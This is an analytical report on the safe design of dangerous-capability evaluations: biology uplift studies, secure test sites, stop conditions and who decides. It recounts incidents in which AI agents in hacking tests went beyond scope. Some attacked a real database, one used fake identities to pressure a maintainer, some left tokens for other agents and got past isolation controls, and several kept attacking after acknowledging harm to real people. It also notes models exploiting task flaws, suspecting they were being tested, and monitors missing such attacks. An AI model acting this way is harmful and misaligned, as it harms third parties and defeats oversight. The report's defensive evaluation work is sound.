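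The largest experiment of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the study of novices that Marshall and colleagues mention in *BioTIER*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

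The participants attempted five tasks that together model how someone could make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They began with accurate pipetting and went on to growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. All the materials were benign, and the virus only made cells glow green. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

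With AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) without it. On the cell-growing task alone, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. An evaluator who had tested only cell growing could have formed a much more alarming view of what novices can do.

Breaking the work into steps also revealed signs of AI's help that the final results hid. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group. A statistical model of this progress put the probability that AI had helped at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. When few people finish a task, evaluators learn more from how far each person got than from how many finished, which gives them a reason besides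 security to test steps.

The headline result is not very reassuring. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the real rates were far lower. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. When the team pooled all five tasks afterwards, its best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

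Hong and colleagues also list what their changes removed. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. They warn against concluding from the result that participants could set up their own laboratory, and against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable. Before the study, Ho and Berg predicted that such experiments could overstate the danger of AI if they used a ready-made laboratory or an easy stand-in, or understate it if they were short and their participants were less determined than real attackers.

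### Keeping the work on a computer

Most biology tests are run entirely on a computer, which is much cheaper than laboratory work, rules out accidents with dangerous material and avoids giving anyone practice in handling it. Evaluators can also replace other parts of the outside world. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests imitation versions of commercial services such as DNA suppliers, so that an AI agent can place an order that no real supplier receives. However, the answers are still an information hazard, and a computer test produces more of them than a laboratory test would.

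The change could weaken the conclusion that people could act on what the model tells them. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a computer-only counterpart to the laboratory study, also with models from around mid-2025. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience but little or no experience of complex biological experiments, did longer coding tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The team describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which seems to be an odds ratio; the percentages rose a little more than threefold. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent.

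The laboratory study suggests that a novice with AI doesn't perform like a virologist, though a reader of the other study alone might expect that. Participants in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands. Models also often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and a novice may be unable to spot such errors. But the difference between the two studies' results can't be attributed to the laboratory alone, because the participants, tasks and measures of success also differed.

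Scholars who doubt that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons often stress skills that people learn only by doing. If they are right, computer tests miss the main obstacle. Ho and Berg think this view somewhat overstates the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. The laboratory study gives them some support, since more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. A computer test therefore misses more for some tasks than for others, and intuition is a poor guide to which.

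Testing a model without human users is safer still, because no participant learns anything hazardous. But the evaluator then can't tell how much of the model's ability a user could draw on. No fixed correction would solve this, because novices with AI can score lower or higher than a model alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent.

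One of the eight task sets shows how a well-meant change can hide an effect. For a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper describing the method. Those without AI scored 58.2 per cent and those with it 53.4 per cent. The team suspects that the paper already provided much of the help people would have sought from AI. Other flaws could have contributed, since some models refused and the team accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. An evaluator might make the same change for security, handing out an approved reading list so that nobody has to search for dangerous sources. If AI helps most with finding sources, the test would then show no benefit.

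### Moving to a more secure site

An evaluator can keep its questions unchanged by running the test at a more secure site, such as a government facility for classified work, a room of computers with no outside connection, or a secure enclave like the one Trask and colleagues used. Fewer people can then copy the materials, and the developer may never see them. For models that pose a severe enough risk, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limiting even insiders' access, for instance by requiring several employees to log in together.

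Testing at an isolated site can make it harder to elicit everything a model can do. The site may lack internet search, up-to-date software or enough computers, and evaluators may get only a few days there. OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations explains why such limits can change a result. An AI agent works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks what it has done and lets it retry after a mistake. With a simple harness, a model may never complete a task that it can finish with a better one. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session so that the model could keep the important points.

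The amount of computing available also affects a test's results. The playbook cites an evaluation in which UK AISI let models attack simulated computer networks and varied how many tokens, or fragments of text, they could process. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator whose secure site could process only 10 million tokens would have reported a much weaker attacker.

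OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", because the score does not measure the ability the evaluator claims to have measured. If performance is still rising after evaluators have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible, OpenAI asks them to report the result as a lower bound. A test weakened for security falls between these cases, because the evaluator could have obtained a higher score but had a good reason not to. It seems fair to treat such a result as a lower bound too, provided that the evaluator reports what was restricted and doesn't present the score as the most the model can do.

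The playbook also distinguishes between claims about a model's strongest performance, comparisons between models, and claims about safeguards. A restricted site weakens claims about strongest performance most. It weakens comparisons least, since every model faces the same restrictions, though the ranking can still change if one model depends more on a missing tool. It also weakens a claim that safeguards are robust, because an expert attacker may build a custom harness, as UK AISI's testers did when they got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in hacking.

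Evaluators may also want to ask each hazardous question fewer times so that the logs hold fewer answers, but this makes the test more likely to miss an ability. If a model succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, one attempt will usually miss the ability, while ten have about a 65 per cent chance of showing it. OpenAI notes that a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can keep trying.

If evaluators delete the logs too soon, they can't check whether a high score is false. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and discounted those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Evaluators who kept only the scores would have been left with the wrong figure. It is safer to review the full logs at a secure site and delete them afterwards.

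### What does a failed proxy show?

Ho and Berg argue that poor scores on biology tests are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good scores are highly ambiguous. They are right about easy proxies when the evaluator has drawn out the model's best performance. But a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test because it refused, and other models fail because their budget is too small or they lack a tool. Sometimes the task is impossible because a file is missing. The proxy might also require a skill that the dangerous task doesn't.

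A model could even fail on purpose. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. A model might recognise an artificial stand-in more easily than a realistic task, although that study did not examine this.

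To see how much these failures matter, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The evaluator's estimate after the proxy test depends on how often models with the ability pass and how often models without it pass.

| Proxy task | Models with the ability that pass | Models without it that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
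|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, strong elicitation | 90% | 40% | 7% | 49% |
| Easy, weak elicitation | 50% | 20% | 21% | 52% |
| Demanding, strong elicitation | 60% | 2% | 15% | 93% |

Out of 100 models, 3 of the 30 that have the ability fail (30 × 0.1), as do 42 of the 70 that lack it (70 × 0.6). So 3 of the 45 models that fail, or about 7 per cent, have the ability.

With the easy proxy, weak elicitation raises the chance that a model has the dangerous capability despite failing the test from 7 to 21 per cent, but it hardly changes what a pass means. An evaluator working under tight security restrictions can therefore trust a pass more than a fail. If the model succeeds with few tools and a small budget, and nobody finds a shortcut or leaked answers in the logs, better conditions would only strengthen the finding.

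A pass is most informative when models without the dangerous ability would almost never achieve it, as in the last row. Many models that could not help with a weapon answer general science questions well, so those questions do not meet this standard. Making a harmless virus that requires the same techniques as a dangerous one comes much closer. However, failing a demanding proxy leaves more doubt about whether the model lacks the ability than failing an easy one does, which is another reason to start with light tests, as Mougan and colleagues suggest.

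In tests with human participants, the average result can be misleading. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises paying particular attention to the people who do best with AI, because a few highly successful users could pose a significant risk even if most gain little.

### Checking a proxy against the real task

Nobody knows the true pass rates for most proxies, but evaluators can learn something about them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests using occasional laboratory studies (yearly, for example) to find out which abilities matter most, then writing quick automated tests for those abilities. Ho and Berg suggest repeating such work every six months or so, since running it for every new model would be expensive.

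An evaluator could also check whether mild questions can stand in for hazardous ones. It might run 20 of its 200 hazardous questions on several models at a secure site, then run the mild questions on the same models. If the models that do well on one set also do well on the other, the mild questions are probably a good substitute, and the evaluator can keep the hazardous ones locked away for most later tests. It would have to repeat the check when models improve, because a new model might learn the mild and hazardous material at different rates.

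The Institute also describes a method that needs no hazardous questions. An evaluator can use ordinary questions to compare a new model with one already tested in a laboratory study. In the Institute's example, the older model gave substantial help with making viruses, and the new one does much worse on questions about laboratory problems, so the developer concludes that the new model's risk is manageable. The comparison can't show this for a model stronger than the one in the study. Hong and colleagues tested models from summer 2025, so a newer model that outscores them on every biology test would need its own laboratory study.

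## When should a test already under way be stopped?

An evaluator may choose the safest useful version of a test and still find, once it is running, that it is causing harm outside the test environment. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, both disclosed cases in which AI agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. These were failures of monitoring, scope or isolation, and nobody stole any test materials. But UK AISI's agents left hazardous artefacts on the public internet, where later agents found and reused some of them.

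### UK AISI's deliberate internet access

According to its *Incident Report* (August 2026), UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they would work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

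In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance, since no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. One agent also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

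This kind of reuse also damages the results. Once agents can use what earlier agents left behind, the runs are no longer independent, and a later agent may succeed because of an earlier one's work. Even an evaluator that cared only about the scores would therefore have had a reason to stop the test.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because UK AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

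UK AISI gives several causes. Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits, although agents also exceeded those limits in runs with the instructions they needed. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but as OpenAI points out, it did not explain how agents could use the open internet. UK AISI had also judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

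### Irregular's accidental internet access

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. The instructions gave the agent a fictional company's name and the addresses of its simulated systems. Irregular usually checks that such names are unused, but it missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Irregular had not meant its agents to reach the internet, but in a handful of runs they attacked the real site and got into a production database.

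The developers describe the cause differently. OpenAI blames a misconfigured test environment and says the instructions stated that its models had no internet access. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its own case to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. The same flaw affected a Meta model. If a developer and an evaluator can disagree about whether a test is connected to the internet, someone should check the connection itself before the first run.

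After working on the problem with a customer, Irregular disabled the test and reviewed the logs. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12, but the two tests were so different that comparing the rates reveals little about the models.

Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so even a rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves a substantial chance of an incident. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 simulations would have a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one. Someone who read a random 1 per cent of the logs would almost certainly miss a single incident.

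Automatic monitoring is difficult too. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of what the agents are supposed to do, because the test consists of simulated attacks. Suppose a monitor catches every real incident but wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary runs. In 10,000 runs with one real incident, it would raise about 100 false alarms. If each took half an hour to check, one person would need 50 hours to check them all.

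### What short deadlines do to the freedom to pause

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so checking those alarms could take all the time available. A one-day pause would use up between a third and a half of that time, compared with a twentieth of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside testing.

Irregular does not blame its deadlines for the incident. It promises new procedures that will prevent such mistakes "while meeting the constraints of the testing process", which suggests that it expects the deadlines to stay. But a deadline can change whether a pause seems worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm from ignoring a real one, and *D* the cost of pausing to check. Pausing is worthwhile when

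*pH* > *D*, or *p* > *D* / *H*

If the harm from continuing despite a real alarm (*H*) is 50 times the harm from pausing (*D*), the evaluator should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2 per cent. Now suppose the developer will release the model on Friday whatever happens, so a paused test would finish too late to be useful. If that makes pausing ten times as harmful, the evaluator should pause only when the chance exceeds 20 per cent. On its own estimates, it would then be justified in ignoring an alarm with a 10 per cent chance of being real. Fear of losing a client would raise the threshold further.

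The evaluator can reduce *D* before the test starts. It can agree with the developer that a safety pause won't count towards the testing time, or run the tests most likely to affect the release decision first. It can also do checks that don't require the model, such as whether a machine can reach the internet, before it gets access to the model. Checking domain names early is not enough, however. Irregular notes that people keep registering new domains, so a name that was fictional when the evaluator wrote the test may be real when the test runs.

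### Can a realistic test also be a monitored one?

Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable, but it does not justify the test that went wrong, because nobody meant the agents in that test to have access. The argument applies better to UK AISI's test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called that experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

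Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, in a separate internal test, the company's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected to the internet by accident, and UK AISI's was connected deliberately. In Martin's view, all of them lacked monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring."

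The two positions are compatible as long as the monitoring works. Irregular's argument is about what agents should be able to reach, and Ciaran Martin's is about whether anyone is watching them. They conflict when an evaluator wants internet access but cannot keep up with the alarms. Martin's rule would then require the evaluator to run fewer simulations at a time or restrict access until it could keep up. That seems right, because an evaluator has to know that a test has gone wrong before it can decide to stop it.

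Restricting access may reduce realism less than evaluators fear. UK AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, which a short list of approved sites could allow. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends using such a list where possible and routing all necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The agents would be unable to research a target freely on the open web, so the evaluator should treat a poor score as a lower bound on their ability.

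Another option is to simulate the internet. In UK AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking scenarios and found that several models made the same kind of unsanctioned attack. Evaluators can therefore study this behaviour without putting real people at risk. But the newer GPT-6 Astra recognised simulations so often that the team left it out of part of the analysis. If later models are equally hard to fool, simulations will reveal less about them, and evaluators will have a stronger reason to want real internet access for the models that could do the most harm with it.

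### Why an agent's own judgement is a poor safeguard

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often did not stop even after it had better information.

The team went back to just before the agent submitted its malicious code in the worst run. In long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has already done. The team added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the team asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

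After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. The team then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

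The explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks, so evaluators should write clear limits into their prompts. But the instruction failed 12 per cent of the time, which is far too often for it to be the only barrier. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally appear in the prompt, and they did not test whether a model would obey the limits more reliably there.

Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable alternative. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a monitor that looked for such reasoning would have missed at least 43 per cent of each model's attacks. The reasoning can also be falsely reassuring. The team cites Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged an earlier incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions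 seem justified.

Stop conditions should depend on what an agent does and which systems it contacts, because an evaluator can check whether a connection went to an approved address without knowing whether the agent thought the address was real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) sets the same standard for the whole test environment, which must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

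### Stop conditions to write in advance

Under the American practices, organisations should decide how they will respond to defined scenarios, automate enforcement, and set criteria for identifying both incidents and near-misses. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The distinction is useful because an evaluator that waits for an incident before stopping a test acts too late.

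The conditions below are inferences from the two cases, and no official body has issued them as a set.

| What happens | Response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to contact an address that is not on the approved list | Block the connection, end the run and check the others | Would have caught Irregular's problem at the first contact |
| An agent contacts a real person, opens an outside account or posts anything publicly | End all runs and start removing what it left | UK AISI's agents did all of these |
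| An agent finds material from another run | Pause all runs | The hazard is spreading and the scores are no longer independent |
| Monitoring fails or falls behind | Pause until it catches up | Nobody would know if another condition had occurred |
| The task has no solution within its limits | Withdraw the task and correct it | Some of UK AISI's prompts suggested this to the agent |
| Someone outside reports suspicious activity | Pause all runs while staff investigate | Outsiders may notice before the evaluator does |

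Software can enforce the first condition without human judgement, which also helps with Irregular's false alarms. Many harmless actions in a hacking test look suspicious, but connections to unapproved addresses should be rare if the list of approved ones is right. This rule would still miss an agent that misused an approved site. UK AISI's agents did much of their damage on GitHub, which many software tests need, so an evaluator might let agents download from such a site but block them from posting.

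The condition on outside reports needs preparation, because people have to know whom to tell. The maintainer in UK AISI's case rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it was harmful opened it in a secure environment. Either could have alerted the evaluator. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up a channel for such reports in advance.

Evaluators can write similar conditions for hazardous biology questions. If they learn during a test that the developer has been keeping logs it promised not to, they should stop sending questions until the two sides have dealt with the problem.

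A written stopping condition is useful only if evaluators can actually stop the test when it is met. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. The American agencies recommend drills. UK AISI's one-hour response is a useful benchmark, but a fast agent can do a lot in an hour, which is another reason to automate the stop for the most clear-cut conditions.

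### What has to happen after the stop?

Switching off an agent does not remove what it has left on other people's computers, and other agents or people can still use that material. UK AISI had to work with GitHub to take down the agents' material and notify the users the agents had dealt with. An evaluator should therefore log every account, file and message that an agent creates outside the test, so that staff know what to remove.

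The evaluator also has to suspend any rule that would delete the logs, because investigators need them to find out what happened and who was affected. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share such evidence. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details.

Restarting a test deserves as much care as stopping it. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. The pause had lasted about two months, which is easier for a government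 institute to accommodate than for a company with a 72-hour contract.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the fixes. UK AISI said in August that it intended METR to review the incident independently, and in the autumn it was sharing transcripts with METR for the review. Neither the review nor the paper on safe testing that Irregular promised appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI said in August that within weeks it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and sets stop conditions. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since adopted new terms.

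### When a better model arrives

UK AISI's most widely applicable change is that staff must now justify internet access in its cyber tests, where it used to be the default. The default had allowed a judgement made about weaker models to stand until someone questioned it. An evaluator could require the same justification for every permission that adds to the hazard, such as switching off safeguards or keeping full logs, and make each approval expire when a more capable model arrives.

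A new approval could begin with a small trial. If each Mythos 5 run had a 21 per cent chance of unsanctioned action, as UK AISI's results suggest, ten closely watched runs would have had roughly a 90 per cent chance of revealing at least one such action, though the figure is inexact because the runs influenced one another. At Irregular's rate, the chance would have been at most 0.1 per cent. A trial can catch common failures before the full test begins, but the evaluator still needs the automatic stop conditions for rare ones.

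Evaluators can also check past tests for similar behaviour that they may have missed. UK AISI is doing this, and METR said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If such an audit finds that an older model had already acted outside a test's limits, the evaluator's approval of that test was wrong when it was given, and the evaluator should recheck other tests it approved on the same grounds.

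## Who should have the final say?

UK AISI, a government body, could decide on its own when to pause and resume its riskiest tests. A private evaluator has less freedom because the developer owns the model, a government may want the result, and a rival may run any test the evaluator declines. If the evaluator, the developer, and the government disagree about whether a test is safe enough to run, the final decision could rest with one of them or with a panel of their representatives.

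### The evaluator answers for its own materials

The evaluator wrote the questions, so it knows which are most hazardous, what the answer key would give away and how much less a milder version would reveal about a model. A developer could judge these things only by reading the questions, and that would mean showing them to more people. The evaluator also has a lot to lose from a leak, because its name is on the materials and other developers may stop trusting it. SecureBio's right to modify or decline a test leaves the decision with the evaluator.

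This reasoning supports letting an evaluator refuse a test better than it supports letting one go ahead. Wrongly going ahead endangers people who had no say, while a wrong refusal holds back the evaluator's own work, which another evaluator may be able to replace.

The main objection to giving the evaluator the final say is that it lacks some relevant information and often depends on the companies it tests. It usually can't inspect the developer's servers, and it doesn't know what intelligence agencies know about who is looking for such material. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that outside organisations that need steady work from developers have a reason to produce favourable assessments. The same dependence could lead an evaluator to accept poor protections.

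Competition adds to the pressure. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. An evaluator that insists on a secure enclave will probably be slower and more expensive than a rival that accepts a promise to delete the logs, so the developer has a reason to hire the rival.

### Eight careful evaluators and one hazardous test

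Leaving each evaluator to decide alone can go wrong even if all of them are careful and honest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2016 paper and called the problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take the same action alone, the action affects everyone, and each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm. Because the action happens if even one of them goes ahead, the decision falls to the most optimistic person, who is also the most likely to have missed a danger.

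Suppose a developer proposes a test whose hazard outweighs its benefit, and eight evaluators each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly running it. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43 per cent, so the chance that at least one runs the test is 57 per cent.

If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer must also agree to the test, which should help. But a developer that wants the test done can keep asking evaluators until one accepts. With an open-weight model, evaluators don't need anyone's permission. The unilateralist's curse, in which one willing group is enough for a risky action to go ahead, also applies to publishing test questions. SecureBio's decision to restrict its BioTIER prompts does nothing about the hazardous questions that SciHazard released.

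Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should talk to one another before acting, or give weight to others' decisions to hold back. The second suggestion can make a large difference. Suppose half of all proposed tests are too hazardous to run, and each evaluator judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. An evaluator that thinks a test is acceptable can be 90 per cent sure of it. If it learns that another evaluator declined the same test, the two judgements cancel out and the chance that the test is acceptable falls to 50 per cent. If three others declined, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

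Evaluators can make this correction only if they know about one another's refusals and the reasons for them. A refusal over careless file storage means little once the developer fixes the storage, but a refusal over the test's content still matters. If confidentiality agreements cover refusals, each evaluator has to decide as if nobody had considered the test before.

### The developer controls access to the model

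The developer is usually the only party that knows how many evaluators have declined a test. It also holds the model's weights and server logs, and can cut off access within seconds if something goes wrong. A careless evaluator could do serious harm with a model that has no safeguards, and the developer is best placed to prevent this by withholding the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, sets out the industry's view in its 2025 report on third-party assessments. It describes outside assessment as a complement to a developer's internal safety work. Developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they think is most likely to produce useful results. They give assessors only the information necessary, and assessors have to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. The Forum adds that few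 outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

The strength of the developer's claim to the final say depends on who owns the test materials. The Forum describes three jobs for outside assessors. In "confirmation", they check or repeat the developer's own tests, so most of the hazardous material belongs to the developer, which has a good claim to decide how others use it. In "robustness" work, they choose their own methods, and a developer that could overrule them on how to handle their questions would gain some control over those methods. In "supplementation", a specialist designs a test for the developer's internal use. The specialist's best chance to refuse comes before handing the test over, because afterwards the developer can run it as often as it likes.

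The main objection to giving a developer the final say is its conflict of interest. It profits from releasing the model, so it could call a test too hazardous when it really fears an embarrassing result. It could also insist on terms that no careful evaluator would accept, then say it had offered access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's arrangements, which give some evaluators employee-like access, will create meaningful oversight.

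The Forum's security requirements also fall mainly on assessors. In its report, the Forum asks assessors to prove that they can protect the developer's information, but it sets no matching requirement for a developer that receives an evaluator's hazardous questions. The developer's knowledge of its own systems justifies letting it decide who may use its model, but not whether an evaluator's answer key will be safe on its servers.

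### The state has secrets and legal powers

In a research memo linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues argue for a larger public role. They ask who should develop tests, not who may refuse to run them, but the questions overlap because whoever builds a hazardous test also has to decide where it is safe to use. They first ask which organisations have the expertise, security clearances, model access and money to develop a test, and then which of those is most suitable, considering speed and independence. Three of their examples show how the answer changes with the material.

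| What the test measures | Who should develop it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access to the model | Government institutes, in-house | The work could need classified information, and the possible harm is severe |
| Whether unclassified information from a model helps people make biological weapons, using uplift studies | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers under a legal duty | The work needs specialists but little sensitive information, and there are many uncertain routes to harm |
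| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using only its inputs and outputs | The same mix | Expertise exists inside and outside government, and much of the information is unclassified |

A comparison of nine auditing systems in other industries found that where risks were high and information was sensitive, public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging. A government can also draw on intelligence about likely attackers and pass laws that force a developer to protect its logs, whereas an evaluator can only ask the developer to protect them.

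The memo acknowledges that government work can be slow and expensive, and that an institute that did everything could become a "single point of failure" if its budget shrank. It also warns against overestimating the need for security clearances, since many biology tests cover ordinary skills such as troubleshooting an experiment. A rule that gave the state every decision about biology would therefore cover many tests that outsiders can handle. Public institutes can also make mistakes, as UK AISI did when it relied on an outdated judgement about internet access.

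A more serious objection is that a government may keep its reasons secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the document. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it and objected to a confidential process. If the rules were unpublished, outsiders could not check whether officials had followed them when declining or demanding a hazardous test.

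A government may also have its own uses for what a test produces. An evaluator sees a log of successful cyberattacks as hazardous, but an intelligence agency might want to keep it. A government's interest in security therefore doesn't guarantee that it would choose to create less hazardous material.

### A panel can catch one person's mistake

A panel could include the evaluator, the developer, a government expert and people with no stake in the result. Its main advantage is that one person's error need not determine the outcome. The table shows what happens if eight people judge a test and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

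| Approvals needed | Chance that a hazardous test goes ahead | Chance that a valuable test doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight | 57% | Almost zero |
| Two of eight | 19% | Almost zero |
| Five of eight | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| All eight | Almost zero | 57% |

The last row shows the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If all eight have to agree, one wrong veto stops a valuable test. Even with four vetoes, one each for the evaluator, the developer, the state and a panel, the chance of losing a valuable test is 34 per cent. Adding vetoes as a precaution therefore makes it more likely that a dangerous model reaches the public untested.

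A refusal is often easier to reverse than a leak, so it may be right to accept more wrong refusals than wrong approvals. Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the chance of a wrong approval by two-thirds and blocks almost no valuable tests. A majority vote of three people would make either mistake only 2.8 per cent of the time.

These figures depend on the members making independent mistakes. If all eight relied on the same faulty briefing and reached the same conclusion, the chance of error would be 10 per cent under every rule. A good panel therefore needs people with different knowledge, such as a virologist, a computer security specialist and someone who understands how a test affects release decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's. A panel would benefit from the same openness,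 because a unanimous vote can hide that everyone trusted one person.

The main objection to a panel is that it takes time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a whole evaluation, and a single meeting could use that up. A panel also increases the number of people who could leak the material. The panel could reduce both problems by approving general rules in advance, hearing only disputes, and working from a description of the questions by category. One member with the right expertise could read a sample to check that the description was fair.

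### Let a refusal withdraw the materials, not end the test

It would probably be best for the evaluator to have the final say over the use of its questions, and the developer over the use of its model. If the evaluator declined a test that the developer still wanted, a small panel would hear the evaluator's reasons and decide whether another organisation should run a similar test, perhaps at a more secure site.

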